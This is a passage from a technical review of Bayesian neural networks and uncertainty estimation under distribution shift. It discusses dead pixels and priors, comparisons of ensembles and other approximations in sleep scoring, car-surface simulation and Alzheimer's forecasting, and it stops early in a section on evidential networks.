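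HMC does poorly on noisy images partly because its individual samples are poor classifiers. Ordinary training searches for the weights that best fit the training data, while HMC draws typical weights from the posterior, and these fit less well. For some clean test images, the predicted probability of the correct label swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next, and only the average was reliable. On noisy images, averaging did not help enough. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with heavy noise, a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network.

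### Why a pixel that is always black causes trouble

In a follow-up study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced much of the problem to features that never vary in the training data. They start with MNIST, where many pixels at the edges of the images are black, with a value of zero, in every image. They call these dead pixels.

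Each unit in the first hidden layer adds up the pixel values $x_i$, multiplied by weights $w_i$. If pixel $k$ is dead, the product $w_k x_k$ is zero for every training image, whatever the value of $w_k$. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on $w_k$. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_k, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) = p(w_k)\,p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)$$

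So the posterior for $w_k$ is simply its prior, and each sample from the posterior contains a random draw for this weight.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead looks for the single setting with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Since $w_k$ has no effect on the fit, only the prior matters. A Gaussian prior is highest at zero, so the penalty shrinks the weight to zero.

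The difference has no effect until the dead pixels take nonzero values. Suppose a corruption gives 100 of them a value of 1, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1, the value the researchers used for their main networks. The corruption then adds the sum of 100 independent random weights to the unit's input. This sum has a variance of 100 × 0.1² = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. In the MAP network, the added term is zero.

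In a linear model, these random terms would average out over the samples and leave the mean prediction unchanged, but in a network with ReLU units they do not. For example, a unit whose input was −1 before the corruption was off. With the random term, it is on in about 16% of samples, and its average output rises from 0 to 0.08. Every unit in the layer receives its own random term, and the later layers process the result. The corruption can therefore make the averaged prediction wrong as well as less confident.

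Dead pixels are the simplest case of a more general problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in the training images. Their joint contribution to a unit is

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

The last term is always zero in training, so the data don't constrain $w_1 - w_2$, and this difference keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the two pixels unequal, the term becomes nonzero and random. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same happens for any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant in the training data. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, the sum must be constant across all patches.

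They checked this by adding noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. Noise in the 50 directions where the training images vary least hardly affected the MAP network but greatly reduced the BNN's accuracy. In the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. The theory also fits which corruptions did the most damage. BNNs handled random noise badly, and it breaks the regularities between pixels. Rotating or shearing the digits mostly preserves those regularities and did much less harm.

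The losses could be large. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the 20-layer BNN was 44% accurate and the MAP network 69%, although the BNN was more than five points more accurate on clean ones. When the researchers added fog to MNIST digits or changed their brightness, one convolutional BNN did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. Convolutional BNNs trained on MNIST were also nearly 20 points less accurate on house numbers than either MAP networks or deep ensembles.

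Very small training sets cause a similar problem even without a shift, because many features happen to be constant across so few images. With 50 MNIST training images, the BNN was 53% accurate on ordinary test digits and the MAP network was 66% accurate. With 1,000 images, both were about 90% accurate.

The mechanism also explains why deep ensembles remain robust under distribution shift. Each member is roughly a MAP network, and the penalty on large weights shrinks its weights on the dead pixels toward zero, so those pixels barely affect its predictions. Without the penalty, those weights would stay at their random starting values.

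### A prior that ignores what never varied

If the prior causes the problem, a different prior might fix it, though priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did not. The HMC study had also proposed lowering the "temperature" of the posterior, which means raising its density to a power greater than 1 so that samples stay closer to the best-fitting weights. On noisy MNIST digits, this closed the gap with ordinary training. In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues found that it helped with noise but worsened performance on some other corruptions, and brought little improvement on average.

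Their own proposal, the EmpCov prior, matches the first-layer weights to the variation in the training inputs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prior for the weights into each unit is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction in which the training inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 dead pixels would add a term with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

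With this prior, BNNs were about as accurate as deep ensembles on many of the shifted datasets, with the largest gains on noise and on images from a related dataset. But on low-contrast CIFAR-10 photographs, the BNN was still worse than a single MAP network, and convolutional networks on MNIST needed a further change to the prior.

The EmpCov prior also doesn't help when a misleading feature varies a lot in training. In one test, ten extra pixels revealed the label in the training digits but not in the test digits. The convolutional BNN was 64% accurate with either prior, compared with 49% for the MAP network and 73% for the deep ensemble. In a fully connected network, the EmpCov prior lowered accuracy from 91% to 87%, because it allows large weights on the pixels that vary most.

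### Is the extra doubt a virtue?

One could defend the default prior by arguing that its uncertainty is justified. The training images contain no evidence about what a lit corner pixel means, so the posterior remains uncertain about it and the members disagree. A user could then treat the disagreement as a warning and ignore the prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues reject this defence. They argue that a model that represents uncertainty well should not be almost completely uncertain about an image that is only slightly altered and still easy to recognise. They also point out that deep ensembles beat single networks at both detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying them, so a user doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

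Confidence did not fall in step with accuracy, which weakens the defence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the BNNs' averaged predictions had better log-likelihood and calibration on average than the MAP network's. But under heavy corruption they were much worse than the deep ensemble's, and for pixelation and one kind of noise at the highest intensity, they were worse than the MAP network's on both measures. The BNNs' doubt was therefore unreliable even as first-order uncertainty, though these scores don't test the posterior spread.

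The disagreement is about the prior. The default Gaussian prior treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as a central one, which is implausible for handwritten digits. The EmpCov prior assumes that whatever never varied in training hardly matters. That is right for noise in the corner of an image, but it can be wrong elsewhere. Suppose one input to the fracture classifier records the faint line seen only in children's bones, so its value is zero for every adult in the training data. With the default prior, the members would disagree about a child's scan, as they should if the line might mean either a fracture or normal growth. With the EmpCov prior, they would all give the line almost no weight and could agree on a wrong answer. The same would happen in a deep ensemble with a penalty on large weights.

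The model has no basis for treating the line and the corner pixel differently, because both are zero throughout the training data. Exact inference cannot distinguish a harmless change from an important one, and neither can a prior based only on the training inputs. Someone has to supply that knowledge, for example by specifying that the edges of an image are irrelevant but the ends of bones are not.

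### Larger models that disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that ensemble members disagree less when the networks are larger, even though a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks and single networks with dropout, varied the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images, and computed the mutual-information measure on test images.

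On MNIST, the measure fell as the training set grew, as they expected, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks with few training images, where they had expected a peak, and this is the "hole" of the title. The wide networks were no less accurate than the narrow ones, so a user who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell below 0.5 for wide networks with little data and for narrow networks with a lot of data. These networks tended to assign lower epistemic uncertainty to house numbers than to ordinary test photographs. Wide networks with a lot of data, the most common case in practice, detected house numbers well.

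The title's "issue of Bayesian Neural Networks" goes further than the experiments can support, because neither ensembles nor dropout sample the exact posterior. The previous section's infinitely wide ReLU network kept a clear posterior variance away from its training inputs, so width alone does not remove the spread under exact inference. The hole at small training sets may also have a simpler cause. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. With a fixed batch size, networks trained on few images take few training steps, and the predictions of members that still give every class nearly the same probability differ little.

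Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the effect of width on MNIST and proposed an explanation. Suppose half of a very large number of networks give a probability of 0 and half give 1, so that the variance of their predictions is 0.25. If someone sorts them at random into groups of ten and averages each group, the variance between groups is only 0.025. With groups of 100 it is 0.0025. The networks disagree as much as before, but most of the disagreement is now hidden within the groups:

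$$I(Y;\text{network}) = I(Y;\text{group}) + I(Y;\text{network} \mid \text{group})$$

The left side is the mutual information for all the networks together. As the groups grow, the first term on the right goes to zero and the second comes to account for all the disagreement.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network resembles such a group because its layers average over many units that could each support a different prediction. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and comparing only their outputs would miss the disagreement inside each one. He also connects the collapse to a theory of infinitely wide networks in which every random start leads to the same trained function, though he calls this link speculative. The link requires that the random starting function has no effect on the trained one. In the linear models of Young's theorem it does have an effect, and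 the ensemble's disagreement persists.

Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in one wide network trained on MNIST. He searched for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the training digits well while overlapping as little as possible. The mutual information among these ten sub-networks was nearly as high as in an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. This shows that a single network contains parts that can disagree, but the search favored differences between the parts, so the amount of disagreement partly reflects the search. The sub-networks also did worse than the original network when he scored unfamiliar images by the entropy of the averaged prediction. Kirsch says that the experiments fit his hypothesis but do not prove it.

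His replication shows why the usual tests can miss a collapse. As the networks became wider, mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, and the average gap between them shrank. The AUROC for detecting clothing still rose slightly, because it depends only on how the images are ranked. A hospital that switched to a wider network and kept its old threshold would refer fewer unfamiliar scans.

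### What newer samplers make feasible

HMC is hard to use for testing whether the exact posteriors of large networks also lose their spread, because every step needs the whole training set. Smaller batches need less computation per step, but they make the gradients noisy. The noise keeps adding energy to HMC's simulated particle, which then moves too fast and samples too widely, an effect called heating.

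Behroozi (2025), in *The Ray Tracing Sampler*, replaces the particle with a ray of light. The ray moves through weight space at constant speed, bending as if through glass whose refractive index depends on the likelihood. Behroozi reports that the sampler is orders of magnitude more resistant to heating than HMC and can cross any region of low likelihood. He used it on networks of up to 1.5 billion weights, the size of the largest GPT-2 language model, with a single consumer graphics card. The paper appeared in *The Open Journal of Astrophysics* in July 2026.

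Running a sampler on a network of that size is easier than showing that the samples represent its posterior. Even after 60 million passes through the data, the HMC chains differed in some of their weights and agreed less on corrupted images. With a sampler that needs less computation, researchers could run several chains on a large network and compare their predictions under shift to see whether the uncertainty hole also appears in the posterior or only in ensembles and dropout. The dead-pixel problem would remain, because even a perfect sampler would draw the weights attached to dead pixels from the prior.

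## What do comparisons on shifted data show?

Practitioners often choose between approximations to the posterior by comparing results on shifted data. These comparisons address four questions, which can have different answers: Did accuracy hold? Did calibration hold? Did uncertainty rise? Did it rise where the errors were? For example, a classifier that returns 50% for every scan from a new hospital has become more uncertain, but its uncertainty no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

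### From corrupted images to natural shifts

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison on corrupted images, text and advertising data. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Deep ensembles generally performed best and variational inference worst. Temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data did little to improve calibration under shift.

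In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) replaced artificial corruptions with shifts that occur in practice, using six datasets from the WILDS collection. These include satellite images for estimating poverty, wildlife photographs, online comments and product reviews. They found that averaging several separately trained Bayesian approximations usually improved accuracy and calibration by a clear margin.

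The exception was fine-tuning large language models (training an existing model further), where ensembles failed. A likely reason is that all the members start from the same pre-trained weights and end up too similar for averaging to help. In this setting, variational inference on the last layer was by far the most accurate method, and a Gaussian fitted to the training path was the best calibrated.

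Seligmann and colleagues also measured whether models were overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half of its cases and right on 80% of them, and 60% confident on the other half and right on 70%. Its ordinary calibration error is 0.10, but its signed error is zero because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. This rarely happened in their experiments, because most models were overconfident almost everywhere or underconfident almost everywhere.

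The main comparison left out a seventh dataset because much of the drop in accuracy on it came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using statistics collected during training. So a model can fail on new data for reasons unrelated to how it represents uncertainty.

### Scoring the sleep of unfamiliar animals

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all four questions. The networks in the study classify every four-second window of rodent brain and muscle signals as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training data were 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, with about 3.5 million labelled windows.

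They tested the networks on 36 recordings of other mice of the same kind and on five new cohorts. One cohort had 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. The other four came from outside laboratories. Two were of ordinary mice (4 and 6 recordings), one was of mutant mice (4) and one was of rats (8). The outside laboratories also placed one of the electrodes differently, so their recordings differed in several ways at once.

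The starting point for most methods was a single network trained in the ordinary way, the MAP network. The researchers compared it with nine alternatives:

- The last-layer Laplace approximation, two kinds of variational inference and stochastic Langevin sampling each explore the weights around one solution.
- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) continues training and averages 200 weight settings from the path into one network. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the same path and averages the predictions of 30 samples from it.
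- The deep ensemble has ten members. MultiSWA averages the predictions of ten SWA networks, and MultiSWAG those of ten SWAG Gaussians.

They did all this for two architectures, U-Sleep, which is purely convolutional, and a CNN-GRU, which adds a layer that carries information from window to window. Each table cell gives the U-Sleep figure before the slash and the CNN-GRU figure after it. Macro F1 is an accuracy score that gives the three sleep stages equal weight. The new-cohort columns show averages over the five cohorts.

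| Method | Macro F1, familiar mice (%) | Macro F1, new cohorts (%) | Log-loss, familiar mice (nats) | Log-loss, new cohorts (nats) | Calibration error, new cohorts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 89.7 / 90.5 | 76.0 / 77.1 | 0.186 / 0.161 | 0.481 / 0.423 | 7.7 / 7.1 |
| MAP with temperature scaling | 89.7 / 90.5 | 76.0 / 77.1 | 0.185 / 0.157 | 0.460 / 0.396 | 7.2 / 7.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 / 90.5 | 76.0 / 77.1 | 0.186 / 0.161 | 0.481 / 0.423 | 7.7 / 7.1 |
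| Variational, fixed width | 90.6 / 91.5 | 75.2 / 79.2 | 0.181 / 0.148 | 0.473 / 0.356 | 8.1 / 7.6 |
| Variational, learned widths | 90.5 / 90.8 | 79.6 / 77.4 | 0.213 / 0.172 | 0.415 / 0.390 | 10.0 / 8.2 |
| Langevin sampling | 91.7 / 91.2 | 80.6 / 78.7 | 0.152 / 0.143 | 0.362 / 0.375 | 6.2 / 6.7 |
| SWA | 91.5 / 91.7 | 78.0 / 77.2 | 0.141 / 0.135 | 0.435 / 0.396 | 6.3 / 7.1 |
| SWAG | 91.7 / 91.8 | 79.2 / 78.8 | 0.138 / 0.137 | 0.376 / 0.361 | 5.5 / 7.0 |
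| Deep ensemble | 91.7 / 91.3 | 82.1 / 79.7 | 0.142 / 0.141 | 0.299 / 0.347 | 4.7 / 6.6 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 / 91.9 | 82.2 / 77.7 | 0.133 / 0.133 | 0.315 / 0.382 | 4.4 / 7.2 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 / 91.9 | 82.5 / 78.9 | 0.133 / 0.136 | 0.311 / 0.352 | 4.8 / 7.2 |

Every method lost accuracy under shift. The single networks lost 13 to 14 points of macro F1 on the new cohorts, while the best U-Sleep ensemble lost about 9. Methods that average several separately trained solutions did best overall, and MultiSWAG had the best average rank on log-loss.

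The ensembles' advantage was much clearer for U-Sleep than for the CNN-GRU. With the CNN-GRU, fixed-width variational inference nearly matched the deep ensemble with only one training run, and MultiSWA was barely more accurate than a single network. Sørensen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals for the ensembles are too narrow, because they drew all the ensembles from the same pool of 20 networks.

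The single networks' calibration error also rose, from below 2% on familiar mice to above 7% on the new cohorts. The deep ensemble reduced it to 4.7% for U-Sleep but only to 6.6% for the CNN-GRU. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that averaging generally improves calibration for both architectures, but the evidence for the CNN-GRU comes mostly from log-loss and a similar measure, the Brier score, which both also reward accuracy.

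A method can be accurate but poorly calibrated, as the older sleep-scoring program Spindle shows. Spindle combines a network with a statistical model of how sleep stages follow one another. On the new cohorts, its chance-corrected agreement with the human scorers was 79.7%, slightly better than any other method's. Yet its log-loss was 0.676, far worse than the single networks', because it almost always gave one stage a probability close to 1.

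### Strange recordings, artifacts and disagreeing scorers

Uncertainty rose on the new cohorts, but proportionally less than the error rate did. The U-Sleep MAP network's error rate rose from 6% to 15%, while its average entropy rose from 0.17 to 0.22 nats. The deep ensemble's error rate rose from 5% to 11%, and its average entropy from 0.18 to 0.32 nats.

Sørensen and colleagues then used the entropy of the averaged prediction as a score. They averaged it over each recording to find recordings from new cohorts. They used it window by window to find artifacts (stretches of disturbed signal), to find windows that two human scorers had labelled differently, and to decide which windows to pass to a person. The last column gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The other columns give AUROC values, and the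 slash again separates U-Sleep from the CNN-GRU.

| Method | New cohorts | Artifacts | Scorer disagreement | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.054 / 0.055 |
| Variational, fixed width | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.076 / 0.049 |
| Variational, learned widths | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.052 / 0.050 |
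| Langevin sampling | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.041 / 0.042 |
| SWA | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.049 / 0.064 |
| SWAG | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.041 / 0.052 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.027 / 0.036 |
| MultiSWA | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.028 / 0.055 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.026 / 0.048 |
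| Spindle | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.043 |

Most averaging methods were better than the MAP network at finding recordings from new cohorts. But SWA, which predicts with a single weight setting and so has no posterior spread, did about as well as the deep ensemble. Spindle, which also has no posterior spread, was the best detector. It ranked the recordings well even though its predictions were almost certain for all of them, with an average entropy of only 0.04 nats on familiar mice and 0.06 on the new cohorts.

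Even the best of these results is modest. The deep ensemble ranked about one in five pairs of recordings in the wrong order, although each day-long recording contains 21,600 windows and averaging over them removes most of the chance variation.

Artifacts were harder to detect, and the deep ensemble, one of the best methods for prediction, was barely better than chance at finding them. The U-Sleep MAP network was worse than chance, with slightly lower entropy on disturbed windows than on clean ones. The largest improvements came from Langevin sampling for U-Sleep and from SWA and its variants for the CNN-GRU, so no method was reliable across both architectures.

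Entropy did help to find windows on which the scorers disagreed, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77, but the single networks already reached 0.75 and 0.76, and averaging brought no systematic improvement. This is expected if scorers disagree because a window is ambiguous, since a single network can already express first-order uncertainty. The U-Sleep ensemble's results also fit this reading, with an AUROC for disagreement of 0.80 for the aleatoric part of the entropy and 0.69 for the epistemic part. However, the aleatoric part was not consistently better than total entropy across methods.

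High entropy is still not a reliable sign of ambiguity. In the outside laboratories' recordings, the U-Sleep ensemble's entropy averaged 0.63 nats on windows where the scorers disagreed and 0.32 where they agreed. On familiar mice, the average over all windows was only 0.18, so a threshold chosen on those mice would flag as ambiguous many outside windows that both scorers found clear.

The training labels also limited what the networks could learn about disagreement between scorers, because one person had scored all the training recordings. Rodent sleep scoring has no universally accepted rules, so that person might always call a certain pattern non-REM sleep when another scorer would call it wakefulness. The training data would not show this difference. A network could therefore be correct to be nearly certain of the first scorer's label and still fail to predict that the second scorer would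 disagree.

The last column of the table comes closest to measuring whether uncertainty rose where the errors were. It also depends on accuracy, so a fair comparison must consider the error rate each method would have if it rejected windows at random. For the U-Sleep MAP network, that rate is 0.152, and rejecting by entropy lowers the average risk by 64%, to 0.054. For the deep ensemble, the rate is about 0.110, and rejecting by entropy lowers the average risk by 75%, to 0.027. The ensemble therefore made fewer errors, and its uncertainty was also better at identifying them.

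But the ensemble's posterior spread does not explain why it ranked best. When Sørensen and colleagues rejected windows by mutual information instead of total entropy, the ensemble's average risk was higher for both architectures, at 0.031 and 0.041. Mutual information also did not clearly improve detection of new cohorts, with AUROC values of 0.80 and 0.83 against 0.81 for total entropy in both cases.

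### Car bodies of a new shape

The sleep cohorts differed in many ways at once. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) varied only the shape of the car. They trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, which normally takes a slow simulation. All 3,252 training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test set had 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars.

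The table gives the error in the predicted pressure relative to the size of the true pressure field:

| Method | Fastback | Notchback | Estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.304 |
| Gaussian process as last layer | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.278 |
| Dropout | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.244 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.280 |

The error was at most 4% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks, but 19% to 35% higher on estates. The Gaussian process's uncertainty became more concentrated around the changed rear of the car on notchbacks, and even more so on estates.

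Since the error barely rose on notchbacks, a weak response to them could be correct. Tangsali and colleagues therefore also use a growth ratio, which divides the relative rise in uncertainty by the relative rise in error:

$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{shifted}}/\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{error}_{\text{shifted}}/\text{error}_{\text{familiar}}}$$

If the error rises by 35% and the reported standard deviation by 20%, the ratio is 1.20/1.35 ≈ 0.89, so the reported uncertainty has grown less than the error.

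To calibrate the uncertainties, the researchers rescaled them using 100 fastbacks they had set aside. This brought the coverage of the prediction intervals close to its stated level on other fastbacks, so rescaling can correct the size of the uncertainty for familiar shapes. All three methods also generally gave higher uncertainty to the parts of the surface where their errors were larger.

The simulations contain no noise, because the same car always gives the same result, but the Gaussian process still learns a residual variance in addition to its posterior variance. Tangsali and colleagues interpret the residual variance as the network's failure to fit the simulation and do not call it aleatoric, which avoids mistaking bias for noise.

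### Alzheimer's patients from another study

In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) found what looks like the expected response to shift. They trained their system on patients from ADNI, a large North American study, and tested it on 300 patients from another study, OASIS-3. One part predicts the diagnosis at the next visit (normal, mildly impaired or demented). Another forecasts three measures over five years: a dementia rating, a score for orientation and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease. They estimate the epistemic uncertainty of these forecasts from five versions of the system, each trained on a different resample of the data.

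Balanced accuracy, which weights the three diagnoses equally, dropped from 88% to 75%, and the AUROC for telling dementia from mild impairment dropped from 0.961 to 0.803. The evidence on calibration comes from ADNI, where 90% intervals contained the true value 89% to 97% of the time, so it doesn't show whether calibration held on the new patients.

Epistemic uncertainty rose while aleatoric uncertainty stayed almost level:

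| Forecast | Epistemic, OASIS-3 relative to ADNI | Aleatoric, OASIS-3 relative to ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia rating | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Orientation | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Hippocampal volume | 1.47 | 1.09 |

Hariharan and colleagues take this to confirm that the system separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, but part of the rise may simply reflect a different mix of patients. They describe OASIS-3 as having more patients with established dementia, and within ADNI the epistemic standard deviation for the dementia rating already increased with severity, from 0.12 for normal patients to 0.60 for mildly impaired patients and 0.96 for those with dementia.

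If the share of patients with dementia rose from 14%, as in the ADNI test set, to 30%, with the rest split evenly between the other two groups, the average epistemic standard deviation would rise by 16% and the aleatoric one by 9%. This would happen even if every new patient closely resembled ADNI patients with the same diagnosis, so a change in the mix of diagnoses could explain some of the 34% rise, though probably not all of it.

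OASIS-3 lacked six of the cognitive measures that the system uses, so the researchers filled in the ADNI averages. They argue that the rise in epistemic uncertainty is therefore a conservative estimate, because the filled-in values don't vary. But few ADNI patients with severe dementia would have an average memory score, so filling one in could also raise uncertainty.

Patients with higher epistemic uncertainty were misdiagnosed more often, with a correlation of 0.34, and the 30% with the highest uncertainty accounted for about 61% of the misdiagnoses. This check is weaker than it sounds because it compares uncertainty in the forecasts of the three measures with errors in diagnosis. A direct test would have compared the spread of the hippocampal forecasts with the errors of those same forecasts.

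The score may still help doctors choose which patients to review, since they want to catch wrong diagnoses whatever the source of the warning. Showing that second-order uncertainty adds information would require comparing it with a simpler score, such as the system's own probability for its predicted diagnosis. The correlation with errors could also reflect the stage of the disease, if patients who are harder to diagnose also have more variable forecasts.

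### Averaging or Bayesian inference?

Deep ensembles did well in many of these comparisons, and Wilson and Izmailov regard them as an approximation to Bayesian averaging. But some of the benefit of an ensemble is guaranteed by arithmetic and needs no Bayesian justification. If $p_m$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct label, then, because the logarithm is concave,

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(-\log p_m\big)$$

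The log-loss of an ensemble's average prediction is never higher than the average log-loss of its members. If two members give the correct label 0.9 and 0.3, their log-losses average 0.65 nats, while their average prediction of 0.6 has a log-loss of 0.51. The gain is zero when the members agree and grows as they disagree more. In the sleep study, the deep ensemble improved on the single networks by 0.044 and 0.020 nats on familiar mice and by 0.182 and 0.076 nats on the new cohorts. The gains were about four times as large on the new cohorts, evidently because the members disagreed more about those animals.

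A Bayesian method has to contribute more than this by choosing better weight settings to average. The sleep study allows a rough comparison, because several of its methods differ in only one step. The figures are reductions in log-loss on the new cohorts, calculated from the first table on sleep scoring:

| Change | U-Sleep | CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten MAP networks instead of using one | 0.182 | 0.076 |
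| Average ten SWA networks instead of using one | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| Replace one SWA network by a Gaussian around it | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| Replace each of ten SWA networks by a Gaussian | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Add a Laplace approximation to the last layer | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Replace the MAP network by Langevin samples | 0.119 | 0.048 |

For U-Sleep, most of the gain comes from averaging separate networks, and once there are ten of them, fitting a Gaussian around each adds almost nothing. For the CNN-GRU, the Gaussians add more than the separate SWA networks. The single U-Sleep networks varied greatly between random starts, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Still, Langevin sampling, the most direct attempt to sample from the posterior, did worse than the deep ensemble for both architectures. On familiar mice, much of the improvement comes from SWA, which doesn't average any predictions.

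Closeness to the true posterior does not seem to make a method robust. Seligmann and colleagues compared different methods' predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues. Modern approximations around a single solution were closer to HMC than deep ensembles were, and ensembles of such approximations were closer still. But HMC did poorly on corrupted images, because it samples weights that the training data leave unconstrained.

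Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. They also find that an ensemble's performance on shifted data follows largely from its performance on familiar data, and that disagreement between members adds little to uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data.

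The sleep results support them on detection, since one SWA network identified new cohorts about as well as ten MAP networks, but count against them on prediction. For U-Sleep, SWA and the deep ensemble had nearly the same log-loss on familiar mice (0.141 and 0.142), but SWA's was higher on the new cohorts (0.435, compared with 0.299 for the ensemble). The difference was smaller but in the same direction for the CNN-GRU.

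Averaging does not always require several complete networks, either. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) reused networks trained on some kinds of time series to forecast others, such as weather and electricity consumption. The average squared error was 0.389 for dropout, 0.390 for a compact form of variational inference, and 0.396 for deep ensembles with five copies of each network. Standard variational inference was worse, at 0.443. In the car-body comparison, dropout in one network also predicted the pressure on estate cars better than an ensemble of five.

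None of this tests Abe and colleagues' alternative on natural shifts in sleep data. Sørensen and colleagues tried wider networks while choosing their architectures and found no consistent improvement, but they scored these networks only on validation recordings of familiar mice. A fair test would give one large network the same computation as ten small ones and compare them on the new cohorts.

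## Can a network be trained to report second-order uncertainty directly?

A cheaper alternative to ensembles and samplers is to train a single network whose output is already a distribution over label probabilities. Most such networks return the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to $K$ labels. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$ for the sum of the parameters,

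$$\mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha) \propto \prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p_k] = m_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{S+1}$$

The ratios between the Dirichlet parameters determine the average prediction, and a larger sum of the parameters makes the distribution narrower. Dirichlet(1,1) and Dirichlet(50,50) both give each class an average probability of 50%, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for Dirichlet(1,1) and 0.05 for Dirichlet(50,50). Dirichlet(1,1) therefore suits a scan for which the network has no evidence, while Dirichlet(50,50) suits an ambiguous scan.

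In 2018, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales proposed prior networks, and Murat Sensoy and colleagues proposed evidential deep learning. An evidential network outputs evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ labels. The Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, and the uncertainty is $u = K/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$. Dirichlet(1,1) represents no evidence, so $u = 1$. Dirichlet(50,50) represents 49 units of evidence for each label, so $u = 0.02$. Unlike mutual information, $u$ is highest when there is no evidence.

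### Constructing a target

Training examples come with labels, not with correct Dirichlet distributions, so the designers have to construct a target. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, set out the losses side by side. A prior network learns from labelled training inputs and from a second collection of unfamiliar inputs. If $q(\cdot \mid x)$ is the Dirichlet it returns and $\mathbf{e}_y$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, its loss is

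$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[D(\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}+\nu\,\mathbf{e}_y),\, q(\cdot\mid x))\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{unfamiliar}}\big[D(\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}),\, q(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

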